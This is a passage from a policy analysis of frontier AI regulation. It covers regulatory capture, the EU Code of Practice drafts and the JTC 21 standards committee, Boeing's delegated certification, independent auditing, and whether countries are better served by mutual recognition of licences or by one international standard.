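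Suppose a common standard required every licensee to build its own high-security data centre. The largest developers already have one, but a newcomer might need several hundred million dollars to build one. The rule could still be justified, since thieves can steal a small company's model too. But if newcomers could rent space in an equally secure public facility, and the incumbents lobbied to forbid such rentals, the rule would meet all three parts of Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture.

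### Seven places to weaken a requirement

A developer that dislikes a requirement rarely has to defeat it outright, because it can weaken the requirement at any of several points.

| Point | How a developer might weaken it |
|---|---|
| **Scope** | Leave out models that only the company's staff use |
| **Definitions** | Count something as an incident only if it injures someone |
| **Choice of test** | Use an easier test or fewer attempts |
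| **Exemptions** | Excuse any model "similar" to an approved one |
| **Start date** | Make the duty wait for further guidance |
| **Interpretation** | Let the company judge how serious a failure is |
| **Revision** | Demand years of evidence before any update |

Here is how small changes in wording could weaken an imaginary cyber rule at three of these points.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | "This rule applies to every model that a licensee uses or releases." | "This rule applies to every model that a licensee releases." |
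| **Choice of test** | "The licensee must add safeguards if the model completes the attack in any of 72 attempts." | "The licensee must add safeguards if the model completes the attack in most of 10 attempts." |
| **Start date** | "Licensees must comply from 1 January 2028." | "Licensees must comply six months after the authority publishes guidance on the test." |

The new scope lets a company use a dangerous model for its own research with no safeguards. The new test, which requires at least six successes in ten attempts, is even more lenient. A model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time would almost certainly trigger the old rule but would meet the new one less than 1 per cent of the time. The new start date may never arrive, especially if the licensees help to write the guidance. Despite all these changes, a minister could truthfully say that the 32-step attack was still the threshold.

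### Three drafts of the EU's Code

The EU's Code of Practice suits the test well because its thirteen authors published three drafts before the final version. About 1,000 participants could comment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators added general-purpose models to the AI Act late and that ordinary standards committees could not have filled in the details in time.

Companies that build such models also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl, counted 15 American companies among those invited, nearly half the total. Some 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. At the general meetings, they had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the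 third draft, and a participant recalled being told there that only minor changes were still possible.

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesman replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with workshops for providers only. Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. Google was right that developers were outnumbered, but most of the other participants could not question the drafters directly.

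The text changed between December 2024 and March 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory compared the clauses on discrimination and copyright. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, objected to the change on sharing test results in *EU AI Act*, its comment on the third draft. LexisNexis (2025) noted the loss of performance indicators.

| | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Large-scale illegal discrimination** | A risk that developers must examine | Optional, unless it is reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities |
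| **Copyright in other people's datasets** | Carry out due diligence | Make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information |
| **Use of a model to infringe copyright** | Prohibit it | Make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk |
| **Sharing test results** | Encouraged for larger companies | Discouraged |
| **Key performance indicators** | Included | Removed |

The Code clearly moved towards what the companies wanted. There is some evidence that they caused the change on discrimination, since Google and Microsoft had both asked for it in lobbying papers with identical wording. They may not have been the only cause, because the US government was also pressing the Commission to relax the Code. It is less clear that the public interest required the earlier text. The AI Act counts harm to fundamental rights as a possible systemic risk only if the risk is specific to the most capable models,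 and a small model can discriminate against job applicants just as well as a large one.

The companies also lost some arguments. Industry bodies called the outside risk assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. The final Code still requires independent evaluators to test the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or its developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code looks like weak capture at most, because its safety chapter requires much more than most developers had promised voluntarily.

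To help run the process, the Commission hired three consulting organisations with links to the developers. One of them, Wavestone, won a partner award from Microsoft while it was working on the Code. Insiders said the consultants summarised participants' comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The consultants had a motive and an opportunity to favour the developers, but nobody has identified a clause that changed as a result.

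### Who sits on JTC 21

The AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. The Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical details, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the Commission approves a standard from the committee and publishes the reference, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

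CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people, mostly through their LinkedIn profiles.

| | People identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | 54 | 38% |
| **Consultancies** | 24 | 17% |
| **Universities and think tanks** | 23 | 16% |
| **Civil society** | 13 | 9% |
| **Others** | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55 per cent of this sample, but the Commission says more than 200 experts are involved. If there are exactly 200, the true share could be from 39 to 68 per cent, depending on who the missing 57 are.

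The European Commission gave different figures when the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, asked about the committee. It cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still had the majority. Some of the independents may be consultants, which would explain part of the difference. The Commission acknowledged that it holds no official statistics, so neither side can prove its case.

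Who does the work may matter more than how many people take part. An official on one national AI committee said that about twenty people follow the drafting and at most five write the text. National delegations cast the votes, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that Microsoft employees regularly lead the German, British and Irish delegations. These employees have to present the position their national committee has agreed on, but they also help form it.

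None of this shows that a standard became weaker, and the clearest attempt to weaken one failed. Large technology companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the part of the Act on quality management. That standard mainly covers risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. An expert on the committee said the standard's definition of risk would have let companies balance human rights against profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable. Hennessy (2026) found that EU officials had intervened in this work to an exceptional degree, especially on fundamental rights, so the industry did not control the drafting alone.

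### The postponed duties

The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, before the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 it proposed instead to start the duties once standards or other guidance were ready, but no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to make those two deadlines fixed start dates.

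The first two parts of the test are fairly easy to meet, because the Act had set a clear date and the EU moved it. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had called for a two-year pause. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU digital omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* reports that Meta had held 38 meetings with members of three right-wing groups in the current Parliament, up from one in the whole previous term, and that the wider package containing the delay was a priority in those meetings.

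But the Commission also had a good reason, because companies would otherwise have had to comply without knowing the technical rules. Some people close to JTC 21 suspected large companies of deliberately slowing the work. They offered no proof, and a committee can take too long without anyone intending it.

The EU did not postpone its duties for frontier models in the same way, but the Commission cannot enforce them for older models until August 2027, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

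A common standard could avoid this problem with a fixed start date and a strict default, such as the authority's own draft, that applies if the committee misses its deadline. The AI Act already lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". Experts quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* wanted the Commission to do so through an open public process, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no such plans.

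### Boeing's own certifiers

The best-documented case of companies weakening a safety standard by interpretation comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees did this work. Boeing paid them and controlled their careers, while an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

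The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set off MCAS on two flights, and 346 people died.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, but had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. In the meantime, Boeing had made MCAS about four times as powerful and allowed it to act at low speeds, and key FAA engineers did not know. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA understood too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's work on it.

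Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as less than catastrophic, which allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. The rating assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot took more than ten in a simulator in 2012. The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this result and did not pass it on. In a 2016 company survey of employees in this role, 39 per cent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

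This case nearly meets the whole test. The law required the FAA to find the aircraft safe, but its review fell far short of that. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, though a jury acquitted the only one who stood trial. Delegation's share of the blame is less certain. A committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended the delegation system in January 2020, and the FAA could not easily have hired enough engineers to replace it.

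Congress let the FAA continue delegating work to company employees, but required the agency to approve those employees and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. In 2024 another expert panel found that Boeing could still retaliate against them through decisions on pay and layoffs.

An AI regulator that is short of testers will be tempted to delegate tests to developers in the same way. If it does, it should still decide for itself how serious a failure would be, and it should reopen its review whenever the product changes significantly. Otherwise, a developer could get a model approved and then train it further or connect it to new tools, much as Boeing changed MCAS.

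### Opening up the drafting

Limiting companies' seats on a committee works only if the committee knows who works for whom. One expert in AI standards saw people from seven countries raise their hands with very similar opinions, then realised they all had the same manager. A committee should therefore count each corporate group once, whatever countries its staff come from, and require consultants to name their clients.

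The Commission refused to apply its own conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21, arguing that the rules would exclude every AI provider and deprive the committee of technical knowledge. This is a reasonable objection to excluding companies, but not to making them disclose their interests. The committee's code of conduct forbids members from revealing who the other participants are or who they work for.

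Publishing drafts helps outsiders notice changes, as it did with the Code, but doesn't show who asked for them. The public learned about Google's and Microsoft's identical wording only because campaigners obtained the lobbying papers. Drafters could publish every comment with its author's name and a short reason for each important change. Developers would need a confidential way to report security weaknesses, but the drafters could at least disclose that a company had used it.

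Public money can pay for people to represent consumers and workers. The EU gives four accredited organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for standards on all subjects, not just AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Average annual grant |
|---|---|---|
| **SBS** | Small businesses | €1.65 million |
| **ANEC** | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| **ECOS** | The environment | €833,000 |
| **ETUC** | Workers | €366,000 |

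None of the four can vote, but they have some influence. SBS, for example, leads the working group that is drafting the standards on risk management and quality management. The funding would achieve more if drafters gave the groups notice of meetings and more time to comment, since a group with one AI specialist cannot respond to a long draft in a few days.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between a regulator and the companies it regulates, to stop officials from going easy on a future employer. An AI engineer who spends a year away from frontier models may lose much of the knowledge that made them worth hiring, so the authority might have to pay them during the wait. Cooling-off periods also don't address current investments. Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* includes an allegation that the envoy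 owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies. Selling such shares, or handing them to an independent manager, would address that conflict of interest more directly.

### Auditors the company doesn't choose

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to overlook bad results. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Their 2013 article, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, covers 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

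The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations (a fifth of the typical variation between plants), and the worst polluters made most of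 the cuts.

The researchers introduced random assignment, pooled pay and repeat measurements at the same time, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the pooled pay might get a much smaller effect.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose a system of private auditors for the leading AI developers. They share the concern about independence but are less definite about money.

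| | Gujarat trial | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of auditor** | Random | Standard contract terms, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor |
| **Payment** | Fixed fee from a central pool | Urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit |
| **Check on auditors** | Repeat measurements | An "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation |
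| **Conflicts of interest** | Mainly addressed through assignment and pay | Disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods in both directions |

The White House wants each frontier developer to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, these audits will begin with the same arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

A licensing authority could combine the two approaches. If eight licensees each paid $5 million a year into a pool, the authority would have $40 million to pay accredited auditors. It would assign them by lot after removing any with a conflict of interest, and a second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests. If an auditor falsified ten results, the second team would have about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of repeating at least one of them. But repeating a test exposes a false result only if the test is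 reliable. A model that completes an attack once in a hundred attempts could pass one honest audit and fail the next.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder than it was in Gujarat because few organisations can audit a frontier developer. With only three or four qualified auditors, conflicts of interest might leave one candidate or none. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia when no single organisation has all the expertise, but this would make conflicts more likely.

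In Gujarat, auditors could measure the smoke in a plant's chimney, but an AI auditor may have to rely on what the developer shows them. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and say the top two are not yet feasible. Until they are, even an auditor with no reason to please the company could miss what it chose to hide.

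## Mutual recognition or one international standard

A developer that fails to weaken the standard in one country may be able to get its licence in another. How much that matters depends on whether other governments accept the foreign licence, which they can treat in four main ways.

### One model in two countries

Suppose two countries limit how often testers may get past a model's safeguards. Country A allows 1 per cent of attempts and Country B allows 5 per cent. Testers in Country B get past a new model's safeguards in 3 per cent of attempts.

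| Arrangement | What the countries agree | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **One shared rule** | Both adopt the same limit, say 2 per cent | Neither approves it until the developer improves it |
| **Shared floor** | Both require 5 per cent or better, and A keeps its own limit of 1 per cent | B approves it, and A tests it again and refuses it |
| **Recognition of rules** | A accepts B's rules as equivalent to its own | B approves it, and the developer can sell it in both |
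| **Recognition of test results** | A accepts B's measurement but applies its own limit | B approves it, and A refuses it without a second test |

Full mutual recognition means accepting the other country's rules, but many treaties with "mutual recognition" in their titles cover only test results. If A accepts B's rules, its citizens get a model three times as easy to misuse as A's own law allows. If A accepts only B's test results, it keeps its own limit and only spares the developer a second round of tests.

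### Shopping for the cheapest approval

Suppose that complying with the rules costs a developer $10 million in a strict state, $6 million in a moderate one and $3 million in a lenient one, because the strict state demands the most safeguards. Without recognition, a developer that wants to sell in all three pays $19 million if none of the work overlaps. With full recognition, a licence from any one state is valid in all three. A developer that is free to apply anywhere will choose the lenient state and pay $3 million, which is $7 million less than in the strict state.

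Mutual recognition allows regulatory shopping, in which developers apply for a license in the state with the most lenient rules. A stricter state's rules are still law, but they bind only developers that can't or won't apply elsewhere. Its government also sees its own companies at a disadvantage, which gives it a reason to relax the rules.

A floor that costs $6 million to meet would force the lenient state to tighten its rules. The developer would then pay $6 million in either the moderate or the lenient state, but would still avoid the strict one. To get its full level of protection, the strict state would have to apply its extra requirements to models licensed abroad, which means giving up full recognition.

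| Arrangement | Cost of selling in all three states |
|---|---|
| **No recognition** | $19 million |
| **Full recognition** | $3 million |
| **Full recognition above a floor of $6 million** | $6 million |
| **The same floor, with the strict state's additions applied to foreign models** | $10 million |

In the last case, the developer will pay the extra $4 million only if the strict state's market is worth more than that. Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made a similar point in December 2026 when he rejected calls for compulsory independent testing of advanced models. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The EU can take that risk more easily because its market is much larger.

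This example uses cost only as a stand-in for strictness. If the lenient state provided the same safety for $3 million because its testers worked faster, developers would be right to go there. Governments should therefore define a minimum standard by the protection it gives, and let states compete to provide that protection cheaply.

### Developers that don't fit the example

A state-backed developer may not shop around among countries for a licence, because its government can insist on a home licence and refund the $10 million. The government can also quietly waive half the requirements for a favoured company, and states that recognize the licence will continue to treat it as strict.

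Governments can also stop foreigners from testing domestic models. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. It reversed that decision in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain is a close ally, so the US would probably be much less willing to grant a Chinese request for access.

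Published weights cross borders whether or not governments recognize each other's licences. If the lenient state lets a developer publish its weights, people in the strict state can download them the same day, and criminals in another country can use the model against the strict state's hospitals. Refusing to recognize the lenient state's licences prevents neither, so the strict state needs a minimum standard that binds the lenient state too.

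Mutual recognition does not address internal use, because it settles only who may sell in which market. A developer that keeps its best model for its own research has to satisfy only the state where it trains and runs the model. It could build its next data centre in the lenient state, although this is much slower than filing an application there.

### Blackcurrant liqueur and faulty machines

The best-known case of full recognition began with Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur containing 15 to 20 per cent alcohol. The retailer Rewe wanted to sell it in West Germany, where the law required at least 25 per cent in a fruit liqueur. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled against the requirement, holding that a product lawfully made and sold in one member state should normally be allowed on sale in the others.

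The German government had warned that the lowest alcohol content allowed anywhere would become the standard everywhere, which is what happens in the three-state example. The judges replied that buyers could learn the drink's strength from its label. This works for liqueur because the person reading the label is also the one drinking. Labelling an AI model would not protect a hospital from criminals who use the model to attack it, because the hospital never chose the model.

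The court let states keep out products for good reasons, such as protecting public health. For goods that could seriously hurt people, such as machinery and medical devices, the EU mostly sets common safety requirements first and then requires every member to admit products that meet them, so recognition depends on a shared rule.

Shared standards have also spread mistakes. Tozzi (2003) describes flawed European standards for mechanical presses and agricultural machinery. A manufacturer could follow them exactly and still build a machine that fell short of the law's safety requirements. France challenged the standard for presses in 1997, and Britain invoked a safeguard clause against the one for agricultural machinery in 1998.

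A single certifier can cause similar trouble. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved the company's quality controls, which helped it sell across the EU. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, women in dozens of countries had the implants. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it.

### What happened to the 1998 agreement

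The United States and the EU tried something much less ambitious in their 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition*. Each side would accept the other's tests and inspections but keep its own rules. For example, an American laboratory could certify that a radio met European requirements, and the manufacturer would not have to test it again in Europe. The agreement covered six sectors and more than $50 billion of two-way trade.

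| Sector | Outcome |
|---|---|
| **Telecommunications equipment** | Worked, and still operates |
| **Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other)** | Worked, and still operates |
| **Recreational boats** | Came into operation |
| **Electrical safety** | Suspended by January 2003 |
| **Medical devices** | Stalled |
| **Inspections of drug factories** | Stalled, then succeeded under a new arrangement from 2017 |

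In *Transatlantic MRAs*, Pelkmans and de Brito (2015) conclude that the agreement worked for only about one-fifth of export flows at the time. The problems accumulated in three sectors the EU had added to balance the deal.

Mutual recognition failed for electrical safety because the European and American systems differed too much. European manufacturers generally declare that their own products are safe, and the authorities check them once they are on sale. American employers must use equipment that an approved laboratory has already tested, as Safety and Health Magazine's *OSHA decides against using EU’s electrical safety system* explains. OSHA, the US agency for workplace safety, also insisted on vetting European laboratories itself.

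After the suspension, Kervill, in *MRA US-EU*, told fellow engineers that exporters would go back to the earlier rules. The EU later asked the United States to accept manufacturers' own declarations, but OSHA rejected the request in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010). The European industry association Orgalim (2023) was still arguing for a new agreement and counted 37 product categories that needed an American laboratory's mark.

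For medical devices, EU and US officials got stuck on the formal list of organisations allowed to carry out assessments, according to Clinica's *EU/US devices trade agreement not yet awhile*. ECIPE's *Addressing the Regulatory Divergences in the Medical Devices Sector* later called the attempts to bridge the two systems basically "fruitless" and reported that companies were still repeating clinical trials.

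Mutual recognition worked better for drug factory inspections, but it took 21 years. The 1998 agreement let the EU and US rely on each other's inspections only to a limited extent. The two sides then audited each other's inspectorates in detail. In June 2017 the European Commission confirmed that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected factories to a standard equivalent to the EU's, and European authorities could rely on its results from that November (EMA's *Two additional countries to benefit from EU-US mutual recognition agreement for inspections*).

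The FDA approved the European inspectorates country by country, starting with eight and ending with Slovakia in July 2019. The process took five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. European companies could then stop retesting batches of medicine that American factories had already tested (Fimea's *The EU and the USA reach a milestone on the mutual recognition* (2019)), and both sides could send more inspectors to riskier factories elsewhere.

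### What recognition depends on

These cases suggest that recognition works when governments already want roughly the same thing. Before a later agreement on marine equipment, the U.S. Coast Guard and trade officials compared American and European requirements product by product. Many of those requirements came from the same IMO conventions, so the two sides were mostly recognizing different versions of one international standard. In AI, governments share some worries about weapons and cyberattacks, but they define safety differently.

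Governments also have to trust each other's inspectors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that American developers have agreed to the White House's deadline for hiring outside auditors and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. A foreign government would want to know who chose and paid these auditors before it accepted their findings. If it followed the FDA's example, it would also watch the auditors at work.

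To trust another regulator's certificate, a regulator also needs the data behind it. In 2017 the EU and the FDA agreed on confidentiality terms that let the FDA share full medicine inspection reports, including trade secrets, with EU regulators. A regulator that is told only that an AI model passed can't tell whether the testers made ten attempts or a thousand. But a full report could contain details that help a rival build a better model or help a criminal get round the tested model's safeguards, so governments would probably share less about AI than about medicines.

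Finally, a government needs to be able to suspend recognition quickly. *Title 21* of the Code of Federal Regulations (1998), which put the US–EU agreement into American law, includes separate provisions for preserving regulators' authority and for suspending recognition. Regulators around the world had relied heavily on the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, but they could still ground the aircraft themselves. After the second crash, China did so two days before the United States. An AI regulator could similarly block access to a model that runs on its developer's computers, but suspension would come too late for weights that people had already downloaded.

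### Certifying states instead of companies

An international body could supply some of the trust that governments lack. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization to run the kind of jurisdictional certification that Belfield also recommends. The organization would set minimum standards with national regulators and check whether each state had put them into law and could enforce them. Each certified state would then license its own developers.

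Under this proposal, states would license training runs above about 10^24 operations, the companies that carry them out, and large data centres. Because licensing would start at the training stage, it would also cover models that a company never sells.

Certified states would enforce the system through trade, by refusing to import AI products from uncertified states. They could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. Aviation has a similar mechanism, in which the American regulator, the FAA, judges whether other countries supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico, whose airlines then could not add new flights to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023.

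Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. If a state lost its certificate for letting its companies train models without a licence, the other members would have to stop buying its AI or lose their own certificates. In most treaties, governments have to organise a punishment together, and each would rather leave it to the others. Under this proposal, each member would have its own reason to punish, so members would have to coordinate to let a violation go unpunished.

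Most states would benefit from this arrangement. Countries with large AI companies keep their export markets. Smaller countries could ask the international body to monitor companies for them, which would save the cost of building a specialist agency. Developers' secrets stay with their home regulator, which Trager and colleagues call a "firewall".

The firewall is also a weakness. The international body sees the regulator's work but not the model, so it might not find out if the American or Chinese regulator was lenient with a national champion. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, once compared its inspections to those of lifts, saying that a notice that the building's owner had checked the lift would be less convincing than one from an outside inspector.

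A bigger problem is that the penalties assume other countries can do without the uncertified state. If the United States refused certification, Britain would have to ban American AI or lose its own certificate. A government that worries about losing access because of a testing law would be very unlikely to impose such a ban. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one important market left, others could follow in succession. They also expect export controls will have to change for software, which is much harder to stop at a border than an aircraft.

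Trager and colleagues first support their plan by pointing to similar systems in aviation and shipping. They report that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Aircraft also became far more reliable over the same period, so ICAO is responsible for only part of the decline.

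Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that assesses countries' laws against money laundering and publicly lists those with serious weaknesses. They report that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent of countries in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. This is good evidence that public lists and financial pressure can change laws, but much weaker evidence that they reduce crime. Trager and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether the system reduces money laundering.

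### One mistake everywhere or several chances to catch it

The best argument for a single standard is that a developer couldn't save $7 million by going to a more lenient state, because every state would have the same rules. The TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from a group of American and European consumer organisations, argued that companies could use mutual recognition to escape strict rules. The organisations wanted to keep it out of sensitive areas of health and safety, which would presumably include frontier AI.

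The best argument for several regimes is that they don't all make the same mistake. Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and later in dozens of other countries. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, but very few were American. If the United States had accepted West Germany's judgement, many more American babies would have been harmed.

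Whether several regulators are safer than one depends on how they combine their decisions. Suppose a test passes 20 per cent of dangerous models and fails 10 per cent of safe ones. Three regulators could share one test, or each could run its own test with errors independent of the others'.

| How the regulators decide | Chance that a dangerous model gets through | Chance that they block a safe model |
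|---|---|---|
| **One shared test** | 20% | 10% |
| **Three tests, and one pass opens every market** | 49% | 0.1% |
| **Three tests, and one failure closes every market** | 0.8% | 27% |

Full recognition gives the middle row of the table, because a developer that fails in one state can try the next. The chance that all three tests catch a dangerous model is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent. So several regimes with full recognition can be more dangerous than one shared, imperfect test. If regulators had to tell each other about every failure, and each failure suspended recognition until they had investigated it, the result would move towards the bottom row. Real tests miss some of the same dangers, because a small group of specialists designs many of them, so the differences would be smaller than in the table.

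Refusing a license protects a country less against a dangerous AI model than it did against thalidomide. Kelsey's refusal protected Americans because only pills they took could harm them, but a country that refuses to license a dangerous model can still suffer an attack by someone who uses it elsewhere. An independent regulator can find mistakes that others miss, but its own citizens benefit fully only if other states act on its warning.

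Supporters of having several regimes also value experimentation. One government could require developers to filter their training data while another required stronger monitoring of users, and both could then compare the results. This works for frequent events such as jailbreaks, but it would teach them very little about engineered pandemics, because governments aim to prevent even one. Speed is a stronger argument for several regimes, because a national regulator can change its own test within weeks, while an amendment to an international standard may take two years.

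### Common tests and national decisions

Governments could agree on how to test a model and still decide for themselves whether to approve it. Belfield argues that if the AI safety institutes agreed on the steps for a particular evaluation and each built them into national rules, those steps would amount to a standard. Developers would have reason to support this, since they don't want to give each country access in a different way or undergo repeated evaluations that produce the same evidence.

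Electrical engineering already has such a system. Under International Electrotechnical Commission schemes, testing organisations review each other's work, and countries may not repeat a test that another member has done. AI testing methods are too new for a complete ban on repeat tests, but governments could let any member repeat a small random sample of tests.

Agreeing on the tests will take work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that countries ask for different kinds of evidence and levels of assurance, and that unstandardized test results are hard to verify or reproduce. It suggests building safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) from modules, so that a developer could reuse the same test results in several countries and add whatever each one required.

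Allies have started in this direction with joint tests. In October 2026, Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and work together on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Neither country has promised to accept the other's results.

Mutual recognition would be harder for the United States and China. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could make each country more confident that the other was keeping its commitments, and so widen what they could agree on. At present, American evaluators can freely test China's open-weight models, but Chinese evaluators can't freely test private American ones. China would therefore have to take many more results on trust than the United States would, and would probably want something in return, such as permission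 to observe the American tests.

Even with common tests, a lenient state could approve a model that everyone had measured as dangerous. Countries should therefore decide separately only on matters whose effects stay mostly within their borders, such as what a chatbot may say about politics or whether an employer may use it to screen job applicants. Publishing a dangerous model's weights affects every country at once, as does storing them so insecurely that a thief could copy them, or using the model internally without adequate controls. These decisions need a common minimum standard as well as a common test, even if governments disagree about nearly everything beyond that minimum.
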